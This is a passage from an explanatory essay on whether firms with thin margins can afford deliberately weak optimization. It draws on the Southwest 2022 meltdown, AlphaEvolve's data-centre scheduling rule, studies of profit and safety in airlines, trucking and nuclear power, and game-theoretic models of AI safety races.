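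Ben-Haim suggests a different rule for firms that don't know the probabilities. The firm sets the highest cost it can accept, then picks the plan that could withstand the largest error, relative to its typical error, before exceeding that limit. Suppose the limit is $100. Plan A has an estimate of $96 and a typical error of $4, while plan B has an estimate of $97 and a typical error of $1.50. Plan A would reach the limit if its cost exceeded the estimate by one typical error, while plan B could exceed its estimate by two typical errors and still be within the limit. The firm therefore chooses B, although its estimated cost is 1% higher. If the limit were below $97.60, the firm would choose A.

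### The price of robustness

A plan that leaves no room for error can fail outright. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) presents a way to add some room and calculate what it costs. The user chooses how many uncertain numbers may go wrong at once, a setting called gamma, and the program finds the best plan that still works whichever numbers those are. This avoids the expense of planning for every number to be as bad as possible, which rarely happens.

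In one example, a program chooses from 200 items to make the most valuable load within a weight limit of 4,000. Each item has an expected weight between 20 and 29, but its actual weight may be up to 10% higher or lower. If the program uses only the expected weights, the best load is worth 5,592. That load leaves almost no spare capacity, so it will be too heavy about half the time.

Protecting against every item being 10% too heavy reduces the value to 5,283, a loss of 5.5%. Setting gamma to 36.8 instead gives a value of 5,506, a loss of 1.54%, with at most a 0.57% chance of exceeding the limit.

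The cautious load is worth 86 units less in the model, or 1.54%, but it avoids nearly all of a 50% risk of overloading. It would therefore be cheaper in operation if an overload cost more than about 174 units, or 3% of the load's value. The cost could easily be higher than that if a truck that fails a weight check has to go back and unload.

This protection requires only a small sacrifice because the errors are independent, so items that are heavier than expected tend to offset those that are lighter. If rain made every item 3% heavier, the load with gamma at 36.8 would exceed the limit. Airlines have this problem too, because one storm can close several airports at once.

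### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers over the 2022 Christmas holiday (U.S. Department of Transportation, *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown*, 2023). The disruption cost the company about $800 million before tax in the last quarter of 2022 (Southwest Airlines, *4th Quarter 2022 Financial Results*, 2023) and another $380 million in the next quarter (Southwest Airlines, *1st Quarter 2023 Financial Results*, 2023). Most of the $380 million was lost revenue, as customers cancelled return trips and made fewer new bookings.

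The total of $1.18 billion was about 5% of Southwest's 2022 revenue of $23.8 billion. Even if the airline's costs had equalled its revenue, cutting them by 1% would have saved $238 million a year. The breakdown therefore cost about as much as five years of such savings.

Southwest's disruption began with Winter Storm Elliott. The airline's chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson (2023), told a Senate committee in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* that Southwest had too little winter resilience. The storm was worse than forecast, and problems with de-icing equipment and frozen ground vehicles forced the airline to cancel almost every flight at Denver and Chicago Midway, its two largest stations, for a day or more.

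Southwest based a quarter of its flight crews at those two airports. Crews generally work three-day sequences of flights, known as pairings, so when a crew couldn't leave Denver on Thursday, its Friday and Saturday flights from other cities had no crew. As the storm moved east, more airports had trouble, and the airline began cancelling flights shortly before departure instead of in planned batches.

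The software then failed to produce a workable schedule. Casey Murray (2023), president of the pilots' union, described two separate programs in his testimony at the same hearing. One, which staff called the Baker, rearranged aircraft and passengers but took little account of crews. The other, SkySolver, assigned the crews. The Baker could therefore produce a good plan for the aircraft even when no crews were in the right place to fly them.

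SkySolver also needed current crew locations. Schedulers couldn't record the changes fast enough, so its data went out of date and it could not assign crews to the uncovered flights. The union counted 517 empty flights that Southwest flew to reposition aircraft and crews, and between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day who travelled as passengers. On December 26, Southwest decided to cancel two-thirds of its flights for the next three days to move crews and aircraft back into position. It returned to a full schedule on December 30.

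### Separating the schedule from the software

Southwest flies mostly point to point rather than routing most passengers through a few hubs. Experts who spoke to Denver7 for *Southwest reports $220M net loss in Q4 of 2022* (2023) blamed both this scheduling model and the old software. The federal government also investigated whether Southwest had scheduled more flights than it could handle. The violations the Department of Transportation later announced in *Southwest Airlines* (2023) concerned refunds, flight notices and customer service.

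The schedule helped the disruption spread, because each missed flight affected later flights in other cities. Murray also said that adding 18 cities in 16 months had left the network fragile. In November 2022, Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, acknowledged that the airline had outgrown its tools.

There is better evidence that poor recovery tools turned a bad storm into a week of cancellations. Watterson said Southwest flew about as much in January, when Denver had several snowstorms, and ranked third of ten large American airlines for punctuality. A schedule with no slack would probably have failed again. But January was a much easier test, because Denver and Midway did not close at the same time.

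Southwest had a similar breakdown in October 2021, when thunderstorms in Florida led to more than 2,200 cancellations and cost $75 million, according to Murray. He said other airlines used SkySolver during Elliott without trouble, so the fault was probably in Southwest's outdated processes and the way it connected its systems.

Southwest's management and its pilots' union disagreed about a lot, but both defended the point-to-point network. After an internal review, Jordan said the network needed no structural change, according to Aviation Week's *Southwest Airlines Prepares For Next Winter With New Action Plan* (2023). He also said technology had been overwhelmed but had not caused the breakdown. Both sides had an interest in keeping the network, and Murray also had an interest in blaming management.

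The $1.18 billion can't be divided neatly between the tight schedule and the inadequate software, because each made the other's effects worse. A looser schedule would have broken fewer pairings, and better software could have repaired more of those that broke.

Spare crews and aircraft would have helped, but they are expensive. Spares that added $238 million a year to Southwest's costs would pay for themselves only if they prevented a breakdown of this size at least once every five years. Better recovery tools may have been much cheaper protection. Southwest later spent $112.4 million on its operations control centre, partly on software for recovering from disruptions to aircraft and crews, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order 2025-12-4* (2025). That was less than a tenth of what the breakdown cost.

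Between 2022 and the first nine months of 2025, Southwest rose from sixth to third among the ten largest American carriers for punctuality, and from eighth to third for the share of flights it completed. The department credited the investment, especially in the control centre, and waived the last $11 million of the airline's fine. But Southwest had spent more than $1 billion on its operations overall, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new software.

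The airline needed both a model that included the crews and enough slack to recover when that model was wrong. A weaker setting on the Baker would not have prevented the breakdown, because if a program leaves out crews, its tenth-best plan for the aircraft is likely to leave them out too.

### Google's 0.7%

Google has reported a saving of less than 1% that seems to have been real. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the models then build on the best ones. Google used it to improve the rule that assigns computing jobs to machines in its data centres.

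Each job needs both processor time and memory, so a machine that has run out of memory can't take a new job even if it has spare processors. AlphaEvolve's rule compares the share of a machine's free processors that a job would use with the share of its free memory it would use. It favours machines where the two shares are similar, because those machines are less likely to run out of one resource while they still have plenty of the other.

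The researchers tested the rule in a simulator on past workloads, then on more recent data that the search had not used. The second test guarded against the optimizer's curse, because a rule that looked good only by fitting accidents in the original data would probably have done worse on the new data. After Google deployed the rule, its measurements confirmed the simulated results, and the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

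In a fleet of a million machines, recovering 0.7 percent of capacity would be equivalent to adding 7,000 machines. The recovered capacity is valuable if Google would otherwise have had to buy more, but it would be worth little in a half-empty data centre. The 0.7 percent figure is Google's own measurement of equipment that outsiders can't inspect, so it deserves less confidence than an independent test would.

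The search was extensive, but it produced a rule only a few lines long. Google chose this rule over a neural network partly because engineers could more easily understand, predict and debug it. A trucking firm could similarly use a powerful program to find a simple dispatching rule, then have people check the rule before using it.

### Testing for a one percent saving

A firm that makes the same kind of decision thousands of times can test whether a 1% saving is real. Suppose the trucking firm has 400 trucks and each day randomly assigns half of them to a new planner. After four days, it will have 800 truck-days under each planner. If the cost of a truck's day varies by 10% for reasons unrelated to the planner, a real saving of 1% would be about twice its standard error after four days and four times after 16.

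A test can measure the saving only if the firm records costs accurately and sees them quickly. Fuel data is available the same day, so a test like Virgin Atlantic's experiment with its captains can detect a saving of less than 1%. Driver turnover and engine wear take months to appear, so a short test would miss them. The test also has to compare whole plans fairly. If the new planner takes all the easy loads, the other trucks' costs will rise and the saving will look larger than it is.

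Rare disruptions are much harder to test for. If a serious breakdown happens once every five years on average, a four-week trial has about a 1.5% chance of including one. Suppose a tighter plan saves 1% of revenue on ordinary days but doubles the frequency of a Southwest-sized breakdown from once every ten years to once every five. The extra breakdowns would cost an average of 0.5% of revenue a year, cancelling half the saving, but a four-week trial would almost certainly show the full 1%.

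## Whether thin margins lead firms to cut safety

If a trial is too short to include rare breakdowns, almost any precaution will look wasteful, and a manager with a thin margin will have a reason to cut it. Few firms have run a deliberately weak planner, so there is no record of what they do with one when competition increases. But airlines, trucking firms and nuclear plants have paid for other precautions during periods of strong competition, and researchers have studied what happened to their safety records.

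### Airline profits and accidents

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) tested whether American airlines had more accidents after less profitable years. An airline short of cash may postpone maintenance or reduce training, and owners close to bankruptcy have little left to lose from a crash. The question became urgent after the government deregulated the industry in 1978. Rose explained in another paper that some people feared the airlines' good safety record had depended on the old limits on price competition.

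The study used data on 35 large passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. It defined an accident as an event that caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. Its model predicted each airline's accidents from its operating margin in the previous year, controlling for the number and length of its flights, its experience, its foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected every airline. It used the previous year's margin because an accident itself reduces profit.

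In her data, a margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical variation, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an average airline in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. A margin one point lower is therefore associated with about 1% more accidents, or one extra accident per 30 million departures.

The standard error of this estimate was more than half the estimate, so the result could be due to chance. However, the estimate was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in better and worse years. That comparison makes it less likely that profits and safety are linked only because good managers produce both.

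Rose also studied incidents (hazards that don't end in an accident) at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. The table compares each airline with itself and shows how accidents and reported incidents changed with each extra percentage point of margin.

| Airline size | Flights per year | Accidents | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Under 75,000 | −2.7% | −4.1% |
| Medium | 75,000 to 225,000 | −1.8% | −2.7% |
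| Large | Over 225,000 | −0.7% | +0.7% |

The accident figure for large airlines is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The groups differ more clearly in incidents, but those data are less reliable because airlines report many of them themselves. If struggling airlines report fewer of their incidents, the true effect for small airlines is larger than the table shows. Rose thought large airlines might find it easier to borrow in bad years, and that regulators might watch them more closely.

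Later studies disagree about the shape of the relationship. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, used more data from after deregulation and also found that accidents rose as profits fell. They found that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978, whereas Rose's data, which ended in 1986, showed no rise in risk after deregulation.

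Peter Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accident risk was highest when an airline was close to its profit target, according to BYU, his university. Risk was lower when the airline was doing much better or much worse than in its recent past. Each 10% difference from the target, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Madsen suggests that people take risks to reach a goal, perhaps without realizing it.

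An airline in deep financial trouble is dangerous in Rose's model but fairly safe in Madsen's. Both models predict more accidents as an airline's profit falls from a comfortable level toward its target. If Madsen is right, thin margins are a particular concern, because a 1% difference in costs can often determine whether a firm reaches its target. But the 915 accidents he studied ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane, so his result may mostly describe minor damage.

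### Trucking companies' finances and safety

The link between finances and safety is less consistent in trucking, even though margins there are often thinner. *The Relationship between Motor Carrier Financial Performance and Safety Performance* (Britto, Corsi and Grimm, 2010) found that, among 657 carriers, those with stronger finances in one year had better safety records in a later year. But its models explained less than 15% of the variation in carriers' official safety rankings, according to *A New Look at the Longitudinal Relationship Between Motor Carrier Financial Performance* (Miller and Saldanha, 2016).

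Miller and Saldanha list two studies from 2004 that found no significant link. Another study, from 1995, found that carriers whose revenue per mile had risen had more preventable accidents. This may be because each extra mile is worth more when freight rates are high, which gives drivers and managers a reason to hurry. If so, thin margins are only one source of pressure.

The same researchers argue that most earlier work looked at how profitable a carrier was and ignored whether its profits were rising or falling. If two carriers both earn 4%, the one that earned 8% last year is probably under more strain. The researchers followed publicly traded carriers over several years and found that the level of financial performance and the change in it were each separately related to safety. But publicly traded carriers are mostly large, and Rose found the strongest effects among small airlines.

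A much larger dataset suggests that carriers' safety records don't change much with the freight cycle. The National Academies' *Analysis of Carrier-Level Safety Data* (2024) followed 1,365 carriers with at least 100 trucks from 2009 to 2022. Lasting differences between carriers accounted for more than 70% of the variation in crashes, unsafe driving and poor maintenance. If profits strongly affected safety from year to year, each carrier's record should have varied more. But the analysis had no data on profit, so some of the lasting differences could exist because some carriers' margins are always thin.

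Each doubling in a carrier's size was associated with 14% fewer unsafe-driving violations per truck, so a carrier with 1,600 trucks would have about 45% fewer than one with 100. The National Academies caution that this doesn't prove size makes carriers safer, but suggest that large carriers have more to lose because they face more inspections and have a brand to protect.

### The electronic logging mandate

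Federal rules have limited truckers' working hours since 1937. Throughout that time, drivers, their employers and their customers have evaded the limits when money was at stake, according to *'Data Driven' Review*, a review of a book on surveillance in trucking. Paper logs made evasion easy. In 2012, Congress required long-distance trucks to carry an electronic logging device connected to the engine, a rule that took effect in December 2017. The devices made violations much harder to hide, though the limits themselves didn't change.

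The Department of Transportation had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) checked this prediction against about four million roadside inspections and federal crash records from January 2017 to September 2018. The study compared small carriers with large ones, many of which had installed the devices before they had to.

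Drivers obeyed the limits on hours much more often. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, published in MH&L News, reports that the most serious violations fell by about 36% soon after the mandate and by more than 50% once the government enforced it strictly. But crashes did not fall, and Heavy Duty Trucking reported that they rose by 11.6% among independent owner-operators and by 9% among carriers with two to 20 trucks. Speeding and other unsafe driving also increased, most of all at small and medium-sized carriers that had not used the devices before.

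Scott's explanation, in FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, is that the mandate made drivers less productive, so they tried to work faster. Suppose a driver used to cover 660 miles in 12 hours, averaging 55 miles an hour, but recorded only 11 hours. With an accurate log, the driver has to stop after 11 hours, at 605 miles. At 60 cents a mile, the driver loses $33 a day, but could earn it back by averaging 60 miles an hour. The researchers call this offense displacement, a criminology term for responding to enforcement of one rule by breaking another.

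The evidence that the mandate caused additional crashes is weaker than the evidence that the predicted reduction didn't appear. The data cover only about nine months after the mandate took effect, and drivers or their customers may have adjusted later. The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* says only that the rule "may have" contributed to an increase. The study also didn't measure profit, so small carriers may have reacted differently for reasons other than thin margins, such as having fewer people to plan their drivers' days.

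Even so, the fall in violations shows how much illegal driving there was before the devices. The mandate enforced one precaution, but drivers then gave up another that was harder for inspectors to monitor.

### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities transferred almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Critics worried that the new owners would neglect safety to make money quickly. If competition generally leads firms to cut expensive precautions, these plants should have become more dangerous.

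Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, compared reactors before and after deregulation and found that operating performance improved by 10 percent, mainly because the plants spent less time shut down. An earlier version, Davis and Wolfram (2011), valued the extra output at about $2.5 billion a year. Part of the gain may have been a recovery from long outages at a few of these plants in the late 1990s. The new owners also tended to run several plants each, so it is hard to separate the effect of competition from that of shared expertise.

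Shorter outages could have meant that operators were skipping maintenance. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this by comparing changes in safety at the reactors that moved into competitive markets with changes over the same period at those that didn't. The table gives estimates from an earlier version of the study, in Hausman's *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013). The last column adjusts for how much each reactor ran, because a reactor that runs more has more chances for something to go wrong.

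| Safety measure | Change after the transfer | Change for a given level of output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% | −42% |

Workers' exposure to radiation also fell by 18% on average. None of the overall changes was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, because the events are rare. A typical reactor has less than one unplanned shutdown or power change a year and a fire about once every 14 years. But Hausman could rule out an increase of more than about 6% in unplanned shutdowns or enforcement actions. For a given level of output, the improvements in those two measures were statistically significant.

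The new owners had a strong reason to keep the plants safe, because an unsafe reactor often can't run. A fault may trigger an automatic shutdown, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, can order one. According to government figures that Hausman cites, nuclear plants cost 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour to run, compared with 4.05 cents for fossil-fuel steam plants. If a fossil-fuel plant sets the market price at its own running cost, a 1,000 MW reactor earns about $450,000 a day above its running costs. Spending $1 million to prevent a three-day shutdown would therefore pay for itself.

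Before the transfers, a utility could often charge its customers for replacement power, so it had less to lose from an outage than the new owners, who could not pass on that cost. One of the new owners, Entergy, flew a specialist and his equipment between reactors on the company jet to repair a generator.

This incentive doesn't cover every danger. Hausman points out that a plant can store its spent fuel badly or neglect its security without losing any output, unless the regulator notices. Nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, and the owner would pay only part of the cost of one. As of 2010, each plant carried $375 million of liability insurance, and after an accident all owners would contribute about $112 million per reactor to a shared pool. The federal government was responsible for harm to the public beyond those amounts.

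These reactors also had wide margins over their running costs, so the study is a better test of competition than of thin margins. Hausman warns that the result may not hold for a plant about to close, because its owner has no future profits to protect and may skip repairs. Such a plant is the closest comparison to a trucking firm running out of cash.

### Which precautions last

These studies suggest that competition weakens precautions whose benefits go to other people or arrive late, but not those that keep the firm's own output running. A reactor's owner who skips maintenance may be losing $450,000 a day within weeks. A driver who speeds earns more the same day, while a crash is unlikely on any one trip and would also hurt other road users. Airlines are in between, because they lose passengers and aircraft in a crash, but a postponed repair hardly ever causes one. That may be why profit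 has a fairly small effect on their accidents.

Drivers who own their trucks partly fit this explanation. The National Academies found that fleets made up entirely of leased owner-operators had 32% more driving-hours violations than fleets of employees, but about 5% fewer crashes with injuries and 7% fewer that required a tow truck. Owners may drive more carefully because they could lose a valuable truck in a crash. But these fleets also had 27% more maintenance violations, which is hard to reconcile with owners protecting their trucks. The lower crash rate may instead reflect more experienced drivers.

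The explanation fits the evidence, but no study has tested it across all three industries. Strict regulation could explain much of the nuclear record. Firms also neglect rarely needed precautions that protect their own output, as Southwest did with its planning tools before the 2022 breakdown. Firms may find it easy to cut a precaution whose benefit comes late, even when they would receive all of that benefit.

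Weak optimization is probably more like drivers' rest than reactor maintenance. If a bad plan quickly costs the firm money, someone will notice and add that cost to the planner's objective. That leaves weak optimization to limit mostly harms that fall on other people, come late or haven't happened yet, while dropping it lowers the firm's next fuel bill.

Some weaknesses in the comparison make weak optimization look even more fragile. Unlike a driver who knows that speeding is dangerous, a manager who turns up a planner's setting may not know of any specific danger. All three industries also have safety regulators with inspectors and decades of accident records, while no comparable body checks how hard a routing program searches. Rose's estimate of about 1% more accidents for each lost point of margin is for closely supervised airlines, so it is a poor guide to what would happen to an unsupervised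 precaution.

Weak optimization should in one respect be easier to protect than drivers' rest, because software can record a planner's setting as a single number, while rest depends on what thousands of drivers do each day. But the logging mandate suggests that firms would look for savings elsewhere. A firm that had to keep its quantilizer's q at 0.1 could replace its dispatchers' plans with plans from a stronger program and draw from the cheapest tenth of those. It would comply with the limit on q but lose most of the protection.

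Weak optimization can also improve a firm's own results, as softer selection seems to have done for the simulated robot. A firm that saw such a gain would have a commercial reason to keep the limit on optimization, just as reactor owners had a reason to keep up maintenance. But it would probably set the limit at the level that worked best against the errors it could see, which could be too weak to protect against a rare harm to somebody else.

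## When weak optimization becomes commercially untenable

A firm that limits its planner more strictly than its own profit requires must pay for the difference. Whether it can keep paying depends on its margin, the share of its costs that the planner controls, and what its rivals do. The test below is a simple model that combines the earlier calculations, not an established result in economics.

### A test for one firm

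Suppose every firm in an industry plans weakly and earns an operating margin m. Then all but one switch to full optimization. Planning controls a share s of each firm's total cost, and full optimization cuts the costs in that share by a fraction g, so each firm that switches saves s × g × (1 − m) of its revenue. Competition passes a share p of that saving to customers as lower prices, which the remaining firm has to match while its costs stay the same.

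Strong planning may also cause losses, such as accident claims. Let h be the part of these losses that falls on the firm doing the planning, as a share of revenue. The rivals have to cover h, so they can't cut prices as far, while the careful firm avoids it. The careful firm's margin is then about

m − p × s × g × (1 − m) + h

Here g is the realised gap, not the modelled one. Adding h in full assumes that rivals charge customers for all these losses. If the losses take years to appear, h is zero until then.

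Weak optimization is untenable when this margin stays too low to keep capital in the business. The hypothetical trucking firm has $25 million of capital and $100 million of revenue. If its owners would sell the business if it returned less than 8% on that capital, it needs a margin of at least 2%.

The firm's planner controls $40 million of costs. With complete pass-through and no avoided losses, a gap of 2% would cost the firm $0.8 million and lower its margin from 4% to 3.2%. The firm could afford a gap of up to 5%, and the quantilizer that drew from the cheapest tenth of trusted plans had a modelled gap just under that, at 4.9%.

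Real carriers have less room. The table applies the test to several firms, with h set to zero. The truckload carriers' margins and the airline's margin and fuel share come from the industry figures in earlier sections, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Firm | Margin before | Controlled share | Realised gap | Pass-through | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truckload carrier, 2025 | 1% | 50% | 2% | 100% | 0.01% |
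| Truckload carrier, average of 2022–2025 | 2.4% | 50% | 2% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Airline, fuel only, 2026 | 4.1% | 31.4% | 1% | 100% | 3.8% |
| Regulated utility | 10% | 50% | 2% | 0% | 10% |
| Software company | 40% | 50% | 2% | 100% | 39.4% |

At a 1% margin, the carrier loses practically all its profit. A 1% margin is already below the 2% that the invented firm's owners would demand, so even a carrier that optimizes fully would fail the test in a year like 2025. The average margin over the freight cycle is a better guide. A carrier that earned the four-year average of 2.4% would pass with full optimization or a gap of up to about 0.8%, but would fail with a gap of 2%.

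An airline that forgoes a 1% fuel saving loses 0.3 percentage points of margin, or 0.2 points if its rivals pass on only 66% of their savings to customers, as the legacy carriers did with fuel costs. At least one major US airline already seems to forgo that much by carrying extra contingency fuel.

Airlines also show that the required return is hard to determine. As a group they earn well below their cost of capital, yet most keep flying. Owners who have already paid for aircraft may accept a return too low to justify buying new ones. A small loss of margin may therefore slow an airline's growth long before it forces the airline to close.

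The regulated utility keeps its whole margin because no rival's savings can lower its price. If the regulator lets it recover its costs, customers pay for the weaker planning, which accounts for about 0.9% of their bills. Whether the utility can continue then depends on the regulator. A grid operator is in a similar position.

### What the test leaves out

The test ignores lost sales. In the invented market with 28 equal firms, it shows the margin of the one firm without the 1% saving falling from 3.6% to 2.6%, a drop of 27%. The firm's profit actually fell by 46%, because it also lost about a quarter of its sales. Truckload carriers are easy to replace, so the test probably makes a careful carrier look better off than it is. It should be more accurate for an airline with loyal passengers.

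It also treats the gap as a fixed cost. A carrier with a limited planner might recover the money elsewhere, for instance by giving its dispatchers better information. A carrier with plenty of cash and little debt can stay below the required margin for years if its owners are patient.

Finally, the test counts only the firm's own money, so it leaves out the danger to other people on the road unless someone makes the carrier pay for it. Weak optimization can therefore fail the test even when its benefit to society is well above its cost.

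### Rules, liability, buyers and narrower limits

Each term in the formula depends partly on laws, customers and the firm's own choices. The next table starts from the truckload carrier with a 1% margin and makes one change at a time.

| Change | Carrier's margin |
|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| A rule limits every carrier's planner equally | 1.0% |
| The same rule, but rivals with half the market evade it | 0.5% |
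| Strong planning costs rivals 0.9% of revenue in claims | 0.9% |
| Customers with half the carrier's freight pay it 1% more | 0.5% |
| The carrier limits only a fifth of the decisions, by cost | 0.8% |

As in the market with 28 firms, a limit that binds every carrier costs none of them any profit, and customers pay about 1% more. Drug companies also gain from being early, but they don't all cut safety to get to market sooner. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that this is because regulation, liability and customers already make safety failures expensive for the companies that cause them.

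A firm could comply with a limit on q and still feed its quantilizer more aggressive plans. To be effective, the rule would also have to cover the source of those plans, which is much harder to inspect than the value of q.

Companies in an industry can also write their own rules. American nuclear operators have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, and chemical companies have a programme called Responsible Care. Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, perhaps because it has an agreement with a federal regulator that can impose real penalties. If carriers made an agreement that raised all their costs by 1%, their prices would rise too, and antitrust authorities might treat the agreement as price fixing.

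Foreign rivals are less of a problem in trucking than in AI development. AI companies can relocate fairly easily, and Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, point out that countries may regulate too little to outcompete one another. But a load from Dallas to Houston must travel on Texas roads no matter who plans the trip, so a rule about rosters still applies. An airline on an international route has less protection, because it may compete with a carrier that another country regulates.

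Liability works through h. If tiring rosters raised large fleets' litigation costs and uninsured losses by a quarter, as in the earlier example, the increase would cost fleets with those rosters 0.9% of revenue, and the careful carrier would recover most of its margin.

This works poorly for rare disasters, because a firm can't pay more than it has. Suppose full optimization saves the trucking firm $1 million a year but could cause an accident that does $100 million of harm. If the firm had to pay for all of it, full optimization would stop being worthwhile once it raised the yearly chance of such an accident by one percentage point. But the owners can lose only their $25 million of capital, so for them the limit is four percentage points. Askell and colleagues add that some harms are too diffuse to trace to one company, and that others fall on future generations, who can't sue.

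Compulsory insurance would help with the first of these problems. If the firm had to insure itself for $100 million, it would pay for the risk every year through its premium, and the insurer would have a reason to ask how the planner works. But insurers rely heavily on past claims, which don't exist for harms that have never happened. A carrier could also hand its riskiest loads to small subcontractors with few assets, and an injured person may struggle to collect from a foreign company.

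Some buyers refuse to use a system without guarantees. Over the next decade, Great Britain's power grid will have to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, too many for one central program to schedule. Researchers have developed AI methods for the job, but according to *SAGEflex*, a University of Oxford project, grid operators and the companies that pool these devices haven't adopted them because they lack safety guarantees. *SAGEflex* aims to provide those guarantees, so it has an interest in making this claim. If the claim is right, though, a safe planner in this market won't lose sales to a stronger one that lacks a guarantee.

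Jensen and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars. Few people would buy a fast but unsafe car, so making cars safe may cost a manufacturer little or nothing in sales.

A company shipping freight has much less reason to care how a carrier plans its rosters, because tired drivers mostly endanger other people. It would also struggle to check the planning. Askell and colleagues note that customers can't judge the safety of aviation software and will have the same trouble with complex AI systems. A certificate could help, but a vendor might certify one version of its planner and install another. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for the British research programme that includes the Oxford project, treats as an open problem how a buyer can know that a proof applies to the system it is getting. One advantage of this remedy is that a buyer can demand the same proof from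 a foreign supplier.

A carrier can choose to limit its planner only on decisions that could hurt someone, before any law or customer requires it. If those decisions make up a fifth of its controlled costs, it gives up 0.2% of revenue instead of 1%. Foreign rivals affect this choice no more than domestic ones do. The danger is that managers under pressure to save money may talk themselves into classifying more and more decisions as harmless.

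The narrower limit is the only one that a carrier with a 1% margin can both afford and adopt on its own. A rule for the whole industry would protect more people, but somebody would have to pass and enforce it.

### The safety tax in a race

Jensen and colleagues credit the term "safety tax", meaning what a company gives up by choosing a safer system, to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. For the trucking firm with a 2% gap, the tax is $0.8 million a year, minus the cost of any claims it avoids. A company racing to build a new kind of AI may instead finish second because it chose the safer system.

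Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe how such a race can go wrong. One company cuts safety spending to move faster, and its rivals fall behind and do the same to catch up. The companies end up about as far apart as they were at the start, but all their systems are more dangerous, and every company would have preferred that none of them had made the cuts.

A simple game between two companies shows when companies can avoid this. Each company chooses to be careful or hasty. The table gives one company's payoffs, taken from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*.

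| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Company is hasty | 2 | 1 |

If both companies are careful, neither gains by switching to haste, because 3 is more than 2. If both are hasty, neither gains by becoming careful alone. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, and a game with this pattern is called a stag hunt. If t is a company's confidence that its rival will be careful, care has the higher expected payoff when 3t is greater than 2t + (1 − t), which means t must be above 50%.

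If a hasty company earned 4 against a careful rival instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies would still prefer the 3 each they earn when both are careful to the 1 each they earn when both are hasty. But each would earn more by being hasty whatever its rival did, so trusting the rival to be careful would not be enough to make a company careful.

Askell and colleagues use this kind of table to identify what makes cooperation easier. Trust helps, and so do higher payoffs for care and lower payoffs for haste. Liability and fines reduce the payoffs for haste. It also helps to protect a company that is the only careful one. If the only careful company earned 0.5 instead of 0, a company would need to be only a third confident that its rival would be careful too.

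The danger depends on whether coming first brings a real advantage, and late entrants often do better because they learn from the leader's mistakes. Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them a chance to build trust and to retaliate.

Their paper compares this race with a price war, in which companies would also earn more if they all held back but customers benefit from lower prices. Full optimization in trucking is partly a price war and partly a race to cut drivers' rest, so a rule that restrained both would also deny customers some of the benefit of lower prices.

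### Two models of the race

Jensen and colleagues model companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A company's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance, and a disaster hurts everyone. In their main version, the odds that a company avoids causing a disaster are

A × (computing power spent on safety)^α × (performance)^−θ

The parameter A sets how productive safety work is, α sets how quickly that work yields results, and θ sets how much harder it is to make better systems safe. A large θ means a large safety tax. Performance grows as computing power spent on performance raised to the power β.

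Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a company doubles everything it spends. If θ is 0.5, its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 19%. If θ is 2, they fall by 29%, because the extra safety spending can't offset the added difficulty of making a more powerful system safe. If the companies are identical, more expensive computing power makes the race safer only when θ is greater than α/β, as in the second case.

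A large enough subsidy to one company can make a disaster as unlikely as its funders want. The subsidised company gets so far ahead that it no longer has to neglect safety to win. A small subsidy can backfire by intensifying the race. These results come from computer checks at many settings, not from a proof.

A wide profit margin might protect safety in the same way, but the result about large subsidies assumes that performance matters only for winning a fixed prize, which isn't true in trucking. A carrier earns more from each cheaper route even if it has no rivals, so a subsidised carrier would still have a reason to optimize fully.

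*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs that each choose how much computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

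| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab adopts the slow pace alone | not given | 57% |
| A common rule sets the slow pace for all | 69 months | 6% |

When one lab slows down, its rivals cut the share of their computing power spent on this research only from 50% to 35%. The lab makes up a third of the industry but achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would.

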